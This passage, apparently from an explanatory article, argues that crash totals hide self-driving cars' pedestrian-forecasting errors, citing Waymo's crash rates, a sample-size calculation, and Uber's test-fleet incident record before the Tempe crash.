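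The totals also leave out most forecasting errors. If a car predicts that someone will stay on the pavement, and then brakes in time when she steps out, there is no crash to count. Unnecessary braking appears only if it causes a collision. In the IIHS study, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, according to Smart Cities Dive. That suggests any needless braking by Waymo's cars doesn't outweigh their other advantages, but it doesn't measure how often they brake needlessly.

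Comparing crash rates before and after a change to the forecaster would be more informative, but pedestrian injuries are too rare for this to be practical. Waymo had seven such crashes in 271.3 million miles. If a new forecaster halved that rate, Waymo would need to drive about 1.9 billion miles with each version, seven times the distance it had driven in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Other parts of the software, the cities and the traffic would also change in the meantime.

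Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows why such totals can be a misleading way to judge a forecaster. Its automated test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, according to the NTSB. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, the test car hit a bollard and a parked car, and in the other two, a passing pedestrian vandalised it. No test car hit a pedestrian, although the fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The software did not assign a goal to those people, but if an operator braked in time, that fault would not have appeared in the crash count.
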